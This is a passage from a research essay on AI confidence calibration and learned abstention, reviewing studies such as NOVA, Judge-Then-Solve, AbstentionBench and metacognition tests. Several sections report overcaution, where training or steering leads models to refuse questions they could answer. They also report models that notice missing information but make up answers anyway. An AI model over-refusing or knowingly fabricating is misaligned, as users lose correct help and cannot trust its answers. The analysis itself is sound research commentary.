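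A program then filtered the responses. Of Llama's 96,000 responses, 78,200 had a readable format, 35,255 of those also judged the passages correctly, and 28,790 of those also mentioned the rules. For each question, the program kept the response with the lowest Brier score, which left 4,895 responses. It then kept only the questions that still had a response from all four models and balanced the three kinds of passage set, which left 1,945 examples for fine-tuning each model on its own responses.

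The filter for rule-following looked for keywords such as "rules". It never compared a model's confidence with and without passages, which parametric fallback requires. The confidence targets therefore come from the Brier score, so they are outcome-based.

Choosing the best response in hindsight also makes some of these targets too high. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly but always states 90% confidence. With six responses, about the average number per question that reached the Brier stage for Llama, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that at least one is right. A right response has a Brier score of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the program keeps a right one and trains the model to state 90% confidence on a question it usually gets wrong.

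### NOVA's results

The table averages the results of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The training questions came from HotpotQA, and the other three datasets were new to the models. The "Labels only" version was fine-tuned on the same answers and confidence numbers, without the reasoning in between.

| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New datasets ECE | New datasets AUROC |
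|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Prompt containing the three rules | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Labels only | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

NOVA's gains were as large on the new datasets as on HotpotQA. They persisted when a real search program supplied the passages, with an average ECE of 0.30 compared with 0.49 for an ordinary prompt. Accuracy rose by one or two points for three of the models and fell by about five for Llama.

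Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude from the labels-only version that the gains come from reasoning about noise, not from fitting confidence numbers. The evidence is mixed. Training on labels alone lowered the average ECE of the two ordinary chat models (from 0.41 to 0.35 and from 0.37 to 0.32) but raised it for the two models built to reason at length before answering (from 0.41 to 0.44 and from 0.44 to 0.52). Training on bare answers may have harmed the reasoning models simply by making them reason less.

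NOVA's higher AUROC could also come partly from detecting noise better, since the test questions mix helpful, contradictory and useless passages. The trained models became better at judging passages, by about 10% for the chat models and 5% for the reasoning models.

One experiment comes closer to testing missing knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues took the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's responses and replaced only those to questions without a helpful passage with the trained model's responses. The average ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.30, a larger drop than from replacing either of the other groups. A model has to answer these questions from its own knowledge, so the trained model's confidence may have begun to reflect what it knows. But small models often fail on such questions, so always giving low confidence when no passage helps would also reduce the ECE. Asking the trained model questions without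 any passages would show which explanation is right. The untrained Llama and Qwen models had average ECEs of 0.54 and 0.58 in that setting, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Premises removed from maths problems

Other researchers train models to decline a question instead of stating a percentage. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, began by showing that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to decline. When only right answers earn a reward, a model can earn it by guessing but never by saying "I don't know". After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

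As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for example, deleting a key fact or making a condition vague or impossible. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 87% were unanswerable. Every problem, altered or not, ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. In the table, each arrow leads from the result of ordinary reinforcement learning to the result with 10% unanswerable problems.

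| Model | Declined: unanswerable word problems | Declined: unanswerable factual questions | Right: school maths | Right: competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

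The smallest model hardly learned to decline word problems at this share, but did much better when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

The apparent transfer to factual questions was measured on SelfAware, a collection of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but a model can decline such questions without knowing anything about its own gaps. None of the eight benchmarks contained answerable factual questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything except maths would have scored 100% on SelfAware and lost nothing elsewhere.

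The reward gives little reason to expect more. A right answer to an intact problem earns 1, as does declining an altered one, and everything else earns 0. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the problem is an altered one, and *p* its chance of solving the problem if it is intact. The average rewards are

declining: *u*

answering: (1 − *u*) · *p*

When a problem is clearly intact, *u* is zero, so answering is the better choice however small *p* is. Whether "I don't know" earns a reward depends on what o3-mini did to the problem, not on whether the model would have been right. In this respect the reward resembles a level-based target.

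A model gains by declining hard problems if it cannot tell whether they have been altered. If 10% of problems are altered, *u* is then 0.1, and declining is better when *p* is below 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%. If 50% are altered, declining is better unless the model is certain to solve the problem. This fits the drops in accuracy that Song and colleagues found. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% as the share of altered problems rose from zero to half. When 10% of problems were altered, the Qwen models lost more accuracy on competition problems than on school maths.

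### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Training on altered maths problems carries over to other subjects. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two larger reasoning models mainly on maths and tested them on maths, history, science and medical questions. Across all these tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 53% of the questions that lacked information after reinforcement learning, up from 19%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined 64%, up from 21%.

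The models had often detected the problem before any training. The DeepSeek model's reasoning mentioned the missing information for 45% of these questions, but the model usually made something up and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a maths problem is unsolvable without stating it. Gu and colleagues therefore made the models write whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it. With this method, called Judge-Then-Solve, the two models declined 89% and 72% of these questions.

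In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) taught a model to abstain using a single training problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the rate for the first 16 minutes. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable, and the model learned to match the teacher's output without that instruction. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B declined 86% of unanswerable questions in maths, history and graduate-level science, up from 47%. When Li and Gu instead trained on the problem with the missing rate restored, the model declined 46%. Training on five short prompts with no maths, each describing a situation with too little information, worked nearly as well as the payphone problem, with an average of 77%.

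Li and Gu also trained simple classifiers to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.957 before the model's training and 0.955 after it, so training had not made the model better at detecting missing information. Instead, training made the model less likely to answer when its own reasoning had identified a gap. It answered 43% of such questions before training and 4.5% afterwards. This explains how a single payphone problem could affect answers about history.

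### Refusals on intact questions

Both studies also tested the models on questions that contained all the information needed to answer them, which gives a rough check of whether the training transferred to missing knowledge. Most of the models' answers to these questions were right, so training that only made them more cautious would mainly have replaced right answers with refusals. If training had instead taught them to decline when they did not know the answer, the new refusals would mainly have replaced wrong answers.

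| Model and training | Declined after training | Right answers | Wrong or unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, payphone problem | 3.2% | 90.6% → 87.1% | 9.4% → 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, payphone problem | 2.6% | 92.1% → 89.1% | 7.9% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 7.6% | 91.8% → 86.8% | 8.2% → 5.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 5.3% | 97.5% → 93.4% | 2.5% → 1.3% |

Wrong answers did not become less common with the payphone problem. With Judge-Then-Solve, they fell by a third for one model and by half for the other, far more than if the models had refused questions at random. Even so, at least two-thirds of the refusals seem to have replaced right answers. These are net changes, and training also shortened the models' reasoning, so some answers may have changed for other reasons.

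The partial success of Judge-Then-Solve is surprising because its reward favors guessing over declining on intact questions. A wrong answer to one earns 0 for correctness, while declining earns −1. One possible explanation is that a model without the relevant knowledge can misclassify a hard question as incomplete. Li and Gu observed something similar when they trained models for longer on the payphone problem. The models began to decline more of the difficult science questions, where Li and Gu say real knowledge gaps resemble missing premises.

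### SQuAD 2.0 and the marks of artificial questions

Reading-comprehension researchers faced the problem of artificial examples several years earlier. In the original SQuAD dataset, the answer to every question was a phrase in a given paragraph, so systems learned to pick the most plausible phrase even when the paragraph did not contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look answerable. A strong system's score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 86% on the old dataset to 66% on the new one. People scored 89.5%, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), which also notes that earlier rule-generated questions were less varied and less effective.

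Language models later did better than people on SQuAD 2.0, but the skill did not transfer well. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension (2023)* summarises two follow-up studies from 2021. Sulem and colleagues found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 performed poorly on material from other domains. Asai and Choi found that unanswerable questions remained difficult in two datasets where they arose more naturally.

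*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets? (2020)* suggests one reason. Question-answering models seemed to rely on words shared by the question and the passage, even on unfamiliar datasets. The crowdworkers wrote their trick questions with the article in front of them. This probably left patterns in the wording, comparable to grain in a noisy photograph, that are absent when someone simply wants to know something.

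### AbstentionBench and tests of newer models

Today's models are trained on far more varied text, so results from SQuAD 2.0 are weak evidence about them. AbstentionBench is a broader test, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Kirichenko and colleagues divided the questions into six types: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context, and unclear intent. They tested 20 models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation.

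The results varied greatly by question type. Models declined nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but almost none of the medical questions that lacked key details. SelfAware's questions also have no known answer, so Song and colleagues found their strongest transfer on a type that ordinary models already handle best. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on maths and science.

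Learning to decline one type of question did not always help with another. Kirichenko and colleagues followed a Llama model through the stages of its later training and found that it became better at declining most types of question but worse with those that had missing context. They suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

Only the questions about outdated information directly involve missing knowledge, because they concern events after the models' training. On one dataset of this kind, the models that answered more questions correctly were worse at declining questions whose answers they could not have known.

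Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome (2026)* tested the GPT-5.4 family on 6,069 instructions for robots, each with an image. More reasoning made the models less likely to decline, and their size made little difference. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers (2026)* gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that they could decline to answer. When the right answer was among the options, refusals ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised refusals by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of removing the answer, so a high refusal rate mostly reflects a model's general caution, though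 some refusals may have reflected real ignorance of a specialised subject.

Researchers can also produce that caution artificially. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models (2026)* reports that adding a particular pattern to Llama 3.1's internal activity made it abstain on 98% of questions it could have answered, compared with 3% for a random pattern. A rise in refusals on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which questions it can answer, unless it still answers those it can.

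### From one gap to another

Training transferred best when the subject changed but information was missing in the same way. Many of the history and science questions in Gu and colleagues' tests come from AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues made them unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A model trained on maths problems with a missing fact therefore had to detect another deletion, and it could often do that already. Transfer was weaker when the information was missing for a different reason, as when models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were tested on natural questions.

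Missing knowledge differs more from corrupted input than missing information does, because the prompt contains no gap. Li and Gu do not expect their method to correct subtle factual errors when the teacher detects no uncertainty either. If the model has wrongly learned that the brewery opened in 1987, the copy that acts as its teacher has the same error, and an instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions will not help.

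RLCR grades the model's own answers, which rewards the model for signaling gaps in its knowledge. RLCR's gains carried over to new datasets. NOVA's targets also depend on outcomes, but they are weaker because NOVA chooses responses in hindsight.

A direct test of missing-premise training would use ordinary factual questions with known answers and no accompanying passages. Before training, researchers would ask the model each question 20 times to identify those it nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong. After training, they would compare how often it declines to answer questions in each group. If refusals rose equally in both groups, the model would only have become more cautious. If they rose mainly on the questions it used to get wrong, what it learned from incomplete prompts would have carried over to gaps in its own knowledge. A second copy of the model, trained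 with a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones, would show how much more it could have learned from its own mistakes.

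## Whether confidence follows the model's own state

A model's internal confidence is always a function of the input, even if it reflects the model's own chance of being wrong, because the same picture and question always produce the same confidence. Showing that it also depends on the model requires giving the same input to different models, such as showing the sheep photograph to two models, only one of which can make out the ear tag. Confidence follows a model's own state if it is high on inputs that model gets right and low on inputs it gets wrong, even where another model's results are the opposite.

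Experiments that change only the input give weaker evidence. They can show that confidence responds to something other than damage to the input, but it may only be responding to the general difficulty of the question. Counting forty sheep is hard for most models, and a model could learn to be unsure about such questions without any information about its own answer.

### Four tests

The simplest test uses noise that doesn't affect how well the model answers. In a photo of a steak on a plate, for example, the experimenter adds noise only to the plate and asks about the steak, keeping only questions that the model answers equally well with and without the noise. Any fall in confidence is then a response to the noise itself.

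A harder test withholds information without leaving traces that the model could detect. Editing a photograph always risks leaving traces, but asking two questions about one unedited photograph doesn't. Suppose a sheep's left ear faces the camera and its head hides the right one. A question about the left ear can be answered from the photograph and a question about the right ear can't, though the image is identical for both. Half of the photographs should show the sheep from the other side, so that the model can't use the word "right" to tell which questions are unanswerable.

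The third test uses clean pictures with hard questions that have definite answers. The measure is the error-detection AUROC on these pictures alone.

In the fourth test, two models of different ability give confidence ratings for the same inputs after training on the same confidence targets. Suppose that, of 100 pictures with equal noise, both models are right on 40, only the larger is right on 30, only the smaller is right on 10, and both are wrong on 20. The test measures how often the correct model is the more confident one on the 40 pictures that exactly one model gets right. If the larger model were always more confident, this would happen on 30 of the 40, even if its confidence had nothing to do with its errors. The rate should therefore be calculated separately for the 30 and the 10 and then averaged, which gives such a pair of models (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%. A higher average means that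 confidence follows each model's own errors.

| Test | If confidence reflects only corruption | If it reflects the question's general difficulty | If it follows the model's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless damage | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Information missing, no traces | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
| Clean picture, hard question | Stays high | Falls | Falls if the model is likely to be wrong |
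| Two models, same inputs | Same for both models | Same for both models | Higher for the model that is right |

A model trained on level-based targets should give the results in the last column if corrupted inputs teach uncertainty, and those in the second column if they teach only corruption detection. A third possibility is that models learn uncertainty only when their confidence is scored against their own answers. In that case, a model trained on level-based targets should match the second column, and one trained on outcome-based targets should match the last. A model that has learned only to detect corruption could pass the first three tests without having learned anything about itself. Nobody seems to have run the fourth test on models trained with level-based targets.

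### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists have long argued over whether an animal that declines a hard trial is responding to the stimulus or to its own doubt. In 2001, Robert Hampton tested rhesus macaques that had to remember a picture and pick it out later. On some trials they could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys remembered less after longer delays and declined those tests more often. By itself, this is little proof that they were responding to their own doubt, because the delay is a cue much like the noise level in a photograph, and a monkey could learn that it usually fails after long delays.

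The better evidence is that the monkeys remained accurate after long delays when they could decline the test. A monkey that responded only to the delay would decline long-delay tests regardless of what it remembered, so it would be no more accurate on the tests it accepted than on those it had to take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* also reports higher accuracy on tests that monkeys chose to take. But that comparison pools easy and hard tests, and the monkeys declined more of the hard ones, so it is less convincing than a comparison at one level of difficulty.

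Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had macaques bet on their answers after giving them. A risky bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a safe bet always won one. The risky bet therefore won more tokens on average only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The monkeys chose it more often after right answers than after wrong ones. They had learned to judge their own performance on perceptual tasks, and the skill carried over to a memory task, where a rule about how hard pictures look would not have helped. The payoffs depended on whether the monkeys' own answers were right, so the result supports transfer from outcome-based training but does not test level-based targets.

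The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that such behaviour does not require an animal to think about its own mind. A weak memory may simply make the animal less inclined to answer, so it takes the sure reward instead. This is a serious objection to claims about animal self-awareness, but it matters less for a model's confidence. Even on his account, the animal's choice depends on the state of its own memory rather than on a feature of the stimulus. People who rely on a model need its confidence to fall when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the model represents its own uncertainty as such.

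### Confidence at one level of difficulty

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) adapted experiments of this kind for vision-language models. The models compared the contrast of two patches or the size of two circles, or judged whether a shape was round. At each level of difficulty, the pictures differed only in irrelevant details such as random noise and exact position. They measured internal confidence as the gap between the model's raw scores for the two possible answers.

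In all three tasks, among pictures of equal difficulty, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right more often when the gap was larger. An estimate of difficulty alone could not produce this result. In the contrast task, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.864 using difficulty, 0.907 using the gap, and 0.926 using both. Two of Google's open Gemma models and its commercial Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results.

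As the contrast task became easier, Qwen's confidence rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Statistical theory predicts this pattern for a model whose answer and confidence both come from the same noisy internal evidence. On an easy picture, the evidence usually points strongly to the right answer. When the model is wrong, the evidence probably favors the wrong answer only slightly, so confidence is low. If confidence came from the difficulty of the picture instead, it would rise on easier pictures for both right and wrong answers.

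The results for blurred pictures were less conclusive. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini computer-drawn scenes with varying blur and asked how many objects there were or whether an object was present. Adding internal confidence to the blur level improved the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072, so the models' confidence reflected more than the blur. But as the pictures became clearer, confidence in wrong answers stayed about level in three of the four comparisons and rose in the other, instead of falling. Kumaran and colleagues point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no firm prediction here.

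Internal confidence also reflected a model's knowledge. Qwen correctly identified the more populous of two cities in 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons. Among pairs with similar population ratios, it was again more often right when the gap between its scores was larger. These questions contained no damage, and the uncertainty came from the model's imperfect knowledge.

In a further test, a model could withhold its answer about contrast after giving it, and was told to do so if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. Internal confidence predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the picture's difficulty. The answers the model kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal, which is fair for which answers the model kept, but it kept too few. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and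 91.2% of those were right, far above the 60% in its instructions.

None of this required training on corrupted inputs. A method such as CSP may therefore work partly by connecting stated confidence to a signal the model already has. That would fit the finding that stated and internal confidence match more closely after CSP training.

### Stated and internal confidence in small models

Ferdous's *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compared stated and internal confidence on damaged photographs in two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Neither model had been trained on corruption targets. Internal confidence was the average probability the model gave to the word pieces in its answer. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. It saw every photograph clean and with each of six kinds of damage at three strengths, which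 made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across both models.

Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The prompt contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have encouraged similar numbers. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous measured only its internal confidence. The table shows Qwen's results in six conditions.

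| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The figure for clean photographs depends on a single mistake, so it means only that about 92% of the right answers had higher confidence than that one wrong answer. Another mistake could have given a very different figure. Ferdous calls the difference between stated and internal confidence statistically robust in four conditions, but each has just one error. The second, third and fourth rows are better evidence, because each has seven or eight errors and the 95% intervals for the two measures also do not overlap. SmolVLM's internal confidence was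 less useful. Apart from severe low light, it made more than ten errors in only three conditions, and its AUROC in those three was between 0.67 and 0.77.

In severe low light, Qwen's accuracy fell by 0.77 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its main failure is that its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average internal confidence by only 0.06. Its AUROC of 0.62 is not a serious fault, because its few right answers were probably lucky guesses, and no confidence measure can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

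SmolVLM's confidence also failed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It got 42% right, as expected if it recognised about 23 of the foods and guessed the other 77. If its confidence had been high for the recognised foods and equally low for all the guesses, its AUROC would have been about 0.77, but it was 0.54.

Learning to detect corruption would have helped both models here, because they stayed confident on pictures that were almost black. Some older models similarly mistook noisy photographs for paintings. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, in effect adding a separate corruption detector. That check would catch the nearly black pictures, and internal confidence would identify many of the errors on better ones.

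Noticing the damage does not always lower a model's confidence, though. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but under mild damage its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

### A better corruption detector with worse accuracy

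How well a model's uncertainty separates damaged pictures from clean ones can be a poor guide to how well the model classifies them. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) tested two classifiers of handwritten digits trained only on clean pictures. Each combined the predictions of three networks. The paper's own method, CDEC, was based on how much evidence a network had seen for each class, and the other used Bayesian networks. Both measured epistemic uncertainty as the gap in uncertainty between the most uncertain possible mixture of the three networks' predictions and the least uncertain of the three.

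| Damage | CDEC accuracy | Bayesian accuracy | CDEC corruption AUROC | Bayesian corruption AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.9% | 90.3% | 0.934 | 0.788 |
| Shift of three pixels | 61.7% | 59.7% | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| Covered centre | 74.8% | 71.5% | 0.814 | 0.756 |

The corruption AUROC is the chance that a damaged picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a clean one. Under noise, CDEC detected the damage much better than the method it was compared with, but it got fewer than half of the digits right, while the other method got 90% right.

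This looks like corruption detection without useful uncertainty, but CDEC's high score could also mean that its uncertainty followed its own errors. Both classifiers were about 98% accurate on clean pictures. Noise lowered CDEC's accuracy by about 50 percentage points and the other classifier's by only seven, so CDEC should have been more uncertain about noisy pictures. The shifted digits are evidence against this as a full explanation, because the two classifiers were about equally accurate on them and CDEC still detected the damage better.

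The corruption AUROC cannot show whether confidence follows the model's own state, because it ignores which answers were right. Testing this would require the error-detection AUROC on noisy images alone. Caprio and colleagues report error-detection AUROCs of 0.947 for CDEC and 0.868 for its rival, but these are for clean images.

### Networks trained to predict their own accuracy

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, tested what networks learn from outcome-based targets when the training pictures vary in both noise and contrast. Their networks classified digits or small photographs and had a second output for confidence.

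Webb and colleagues then compared the networks' confidence on pictures with low contrast and little noise to their confidence on pictures with high contrast and a lot of noise, choosing the levels so that the networks were equally accurate on both. Despite the equal accuracy, the networks trained on digits were on average five percentage points more confident on the high-contrast pictures, a bias that people also show.

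The bias depended on what had varied in training. When only contrast varied, it grew to 27 points. When only noise varied, it reversed, and the networks were more confident on the pictures with less noise even though they were no more accurate. Despite outcome-based targets, these networks had learned to rely mainly on the noise level. That worked on their training pictures, where noise largely determined accuracy, but failed when contrast also changed.

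This confirms that scoring a model's own answers does not by itself prevent it from relying on surface cues. It also suggests that varying the training pictures in several ways, so that no single cue predicts errors too well, would reduce this reliance. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) offers another explanation for the bias in people. It shows that even an ideal observer will have the bias when many alternative answers are possible, so varied training may not remove it completely.

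Webb and colleagues also changed the network while keeping the type of picture the same, which is close to the fourth test. They added random noise to the activity of the network's first layer, imitating an experiment in which magnetic stimulation disrupted people's visual cortex. The network became worse at telling the classes apart, but its confidence rose. This is probably because the noise pushed the internal evidence further from the boundary between the classes, often on the wrong side, and the confidence output treated this distance as strong evidence.

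In a separate experiment, the first layer's activity was reduced to 1% of its normal strength. The network could still distinguish the classes fairly well, but its confidence was low and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence in these networks did come from the model's own state in one sense. In networks trained on two classes, the sign of essentially one internal quantity determined the answer, and its size determined the confidence. But the networks had learned how this quantity related to their accuracy under normal conditions, and that relation no longer held once the experimenters disturbed the first layer. A confidence score can therefore depend on the model's internal state and still be wrong about how reliable that state is.

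### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A model may perfectly estimate its chance of being right and still be unable to identify why it is unsure. Suppose a classifier gives "deer" and "horse" 50% each on two groups of photographs. The first group shows distant animals from behind, and people are evenly split on each photograph. The second shows animals from an unusual angle. Half of these are deer and half are horses, and everybody can see which are which, but the classifier cannot distinguish them. Its uncertainty comes from ambiguous photographs in the first group and from a gap in what it has learned in the second.

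With one label per photograph, both groups have about half "deer" labels and half "horse" labels. A prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both, and nothing in the labels indicates that the classifier could do better on the second group. Training on single labels therefore cannot teach it the difference without further assumptions about the data.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solve this problem by collecting labels from two people for each photograph. The two people agree only half the time in the first group of photographs and always in the second. The classifier learns to predict both labels and can use the first person's answer when predicting the second's. If the first answer is "deer", the probability of a second "deer" stays at 50% in the first group but rises to 100% in the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who looks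 at a neighbour's answers, which helps only if the student doesn't already know them.

In use, the classifier needs no second person. It takes its own answer *y*, treats it as the first person's, and calculates how probable the same answer then becomes:

V = p(y) × (p(y again | y) − p(y))

For the ambiguous photographs, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the others, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues proved that, if the classifier is calibrated at predicting pairs, V is the average squared distance between its prediction and the true probability. For the other photographs, the true probability of "deer" is always 0 or 1, so the prediction of 50% is always off by 0.5, which squared is 0.25. When Johnson and colleagues tested the method on the human votes in CIFAR-10H, it gave better estimates than various existing methods.

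The two labels have to be independent. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) proved that if the same label is written down twice, the model learns to copy the first answer. V then measures total uncertainty, with ambiguity and ignorance added together, so it would be 0.25 for both groups of photographs. The paper also extended the method to predicting numbers, such as wind tunnel measurements, which engineers often repeat anyway.

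Outcome-based targets have the same limit when they grade an answer against a single label. RLCR would reward a confidence of 50% on both groups. That confidence is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the answer, but it does not show whether to look for a clearer photograph, which might help with the first group, or to train the model further, which would help with the second.

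Single labels are enough for questions with one definite answer, such as the year a brewery opened. Two reliable experts would give the same year, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. Damage makes some pictures truly ambiguous, and outcome-based training with single labels cannot separate that ambiguity from the model's ignorance. Copying the clean original's label to get a second one does not help, because the two would always match. Two people would have to label the damaged picture independently, without seeing the original, which would remove much of the cost advantage of making training examples by corruption.
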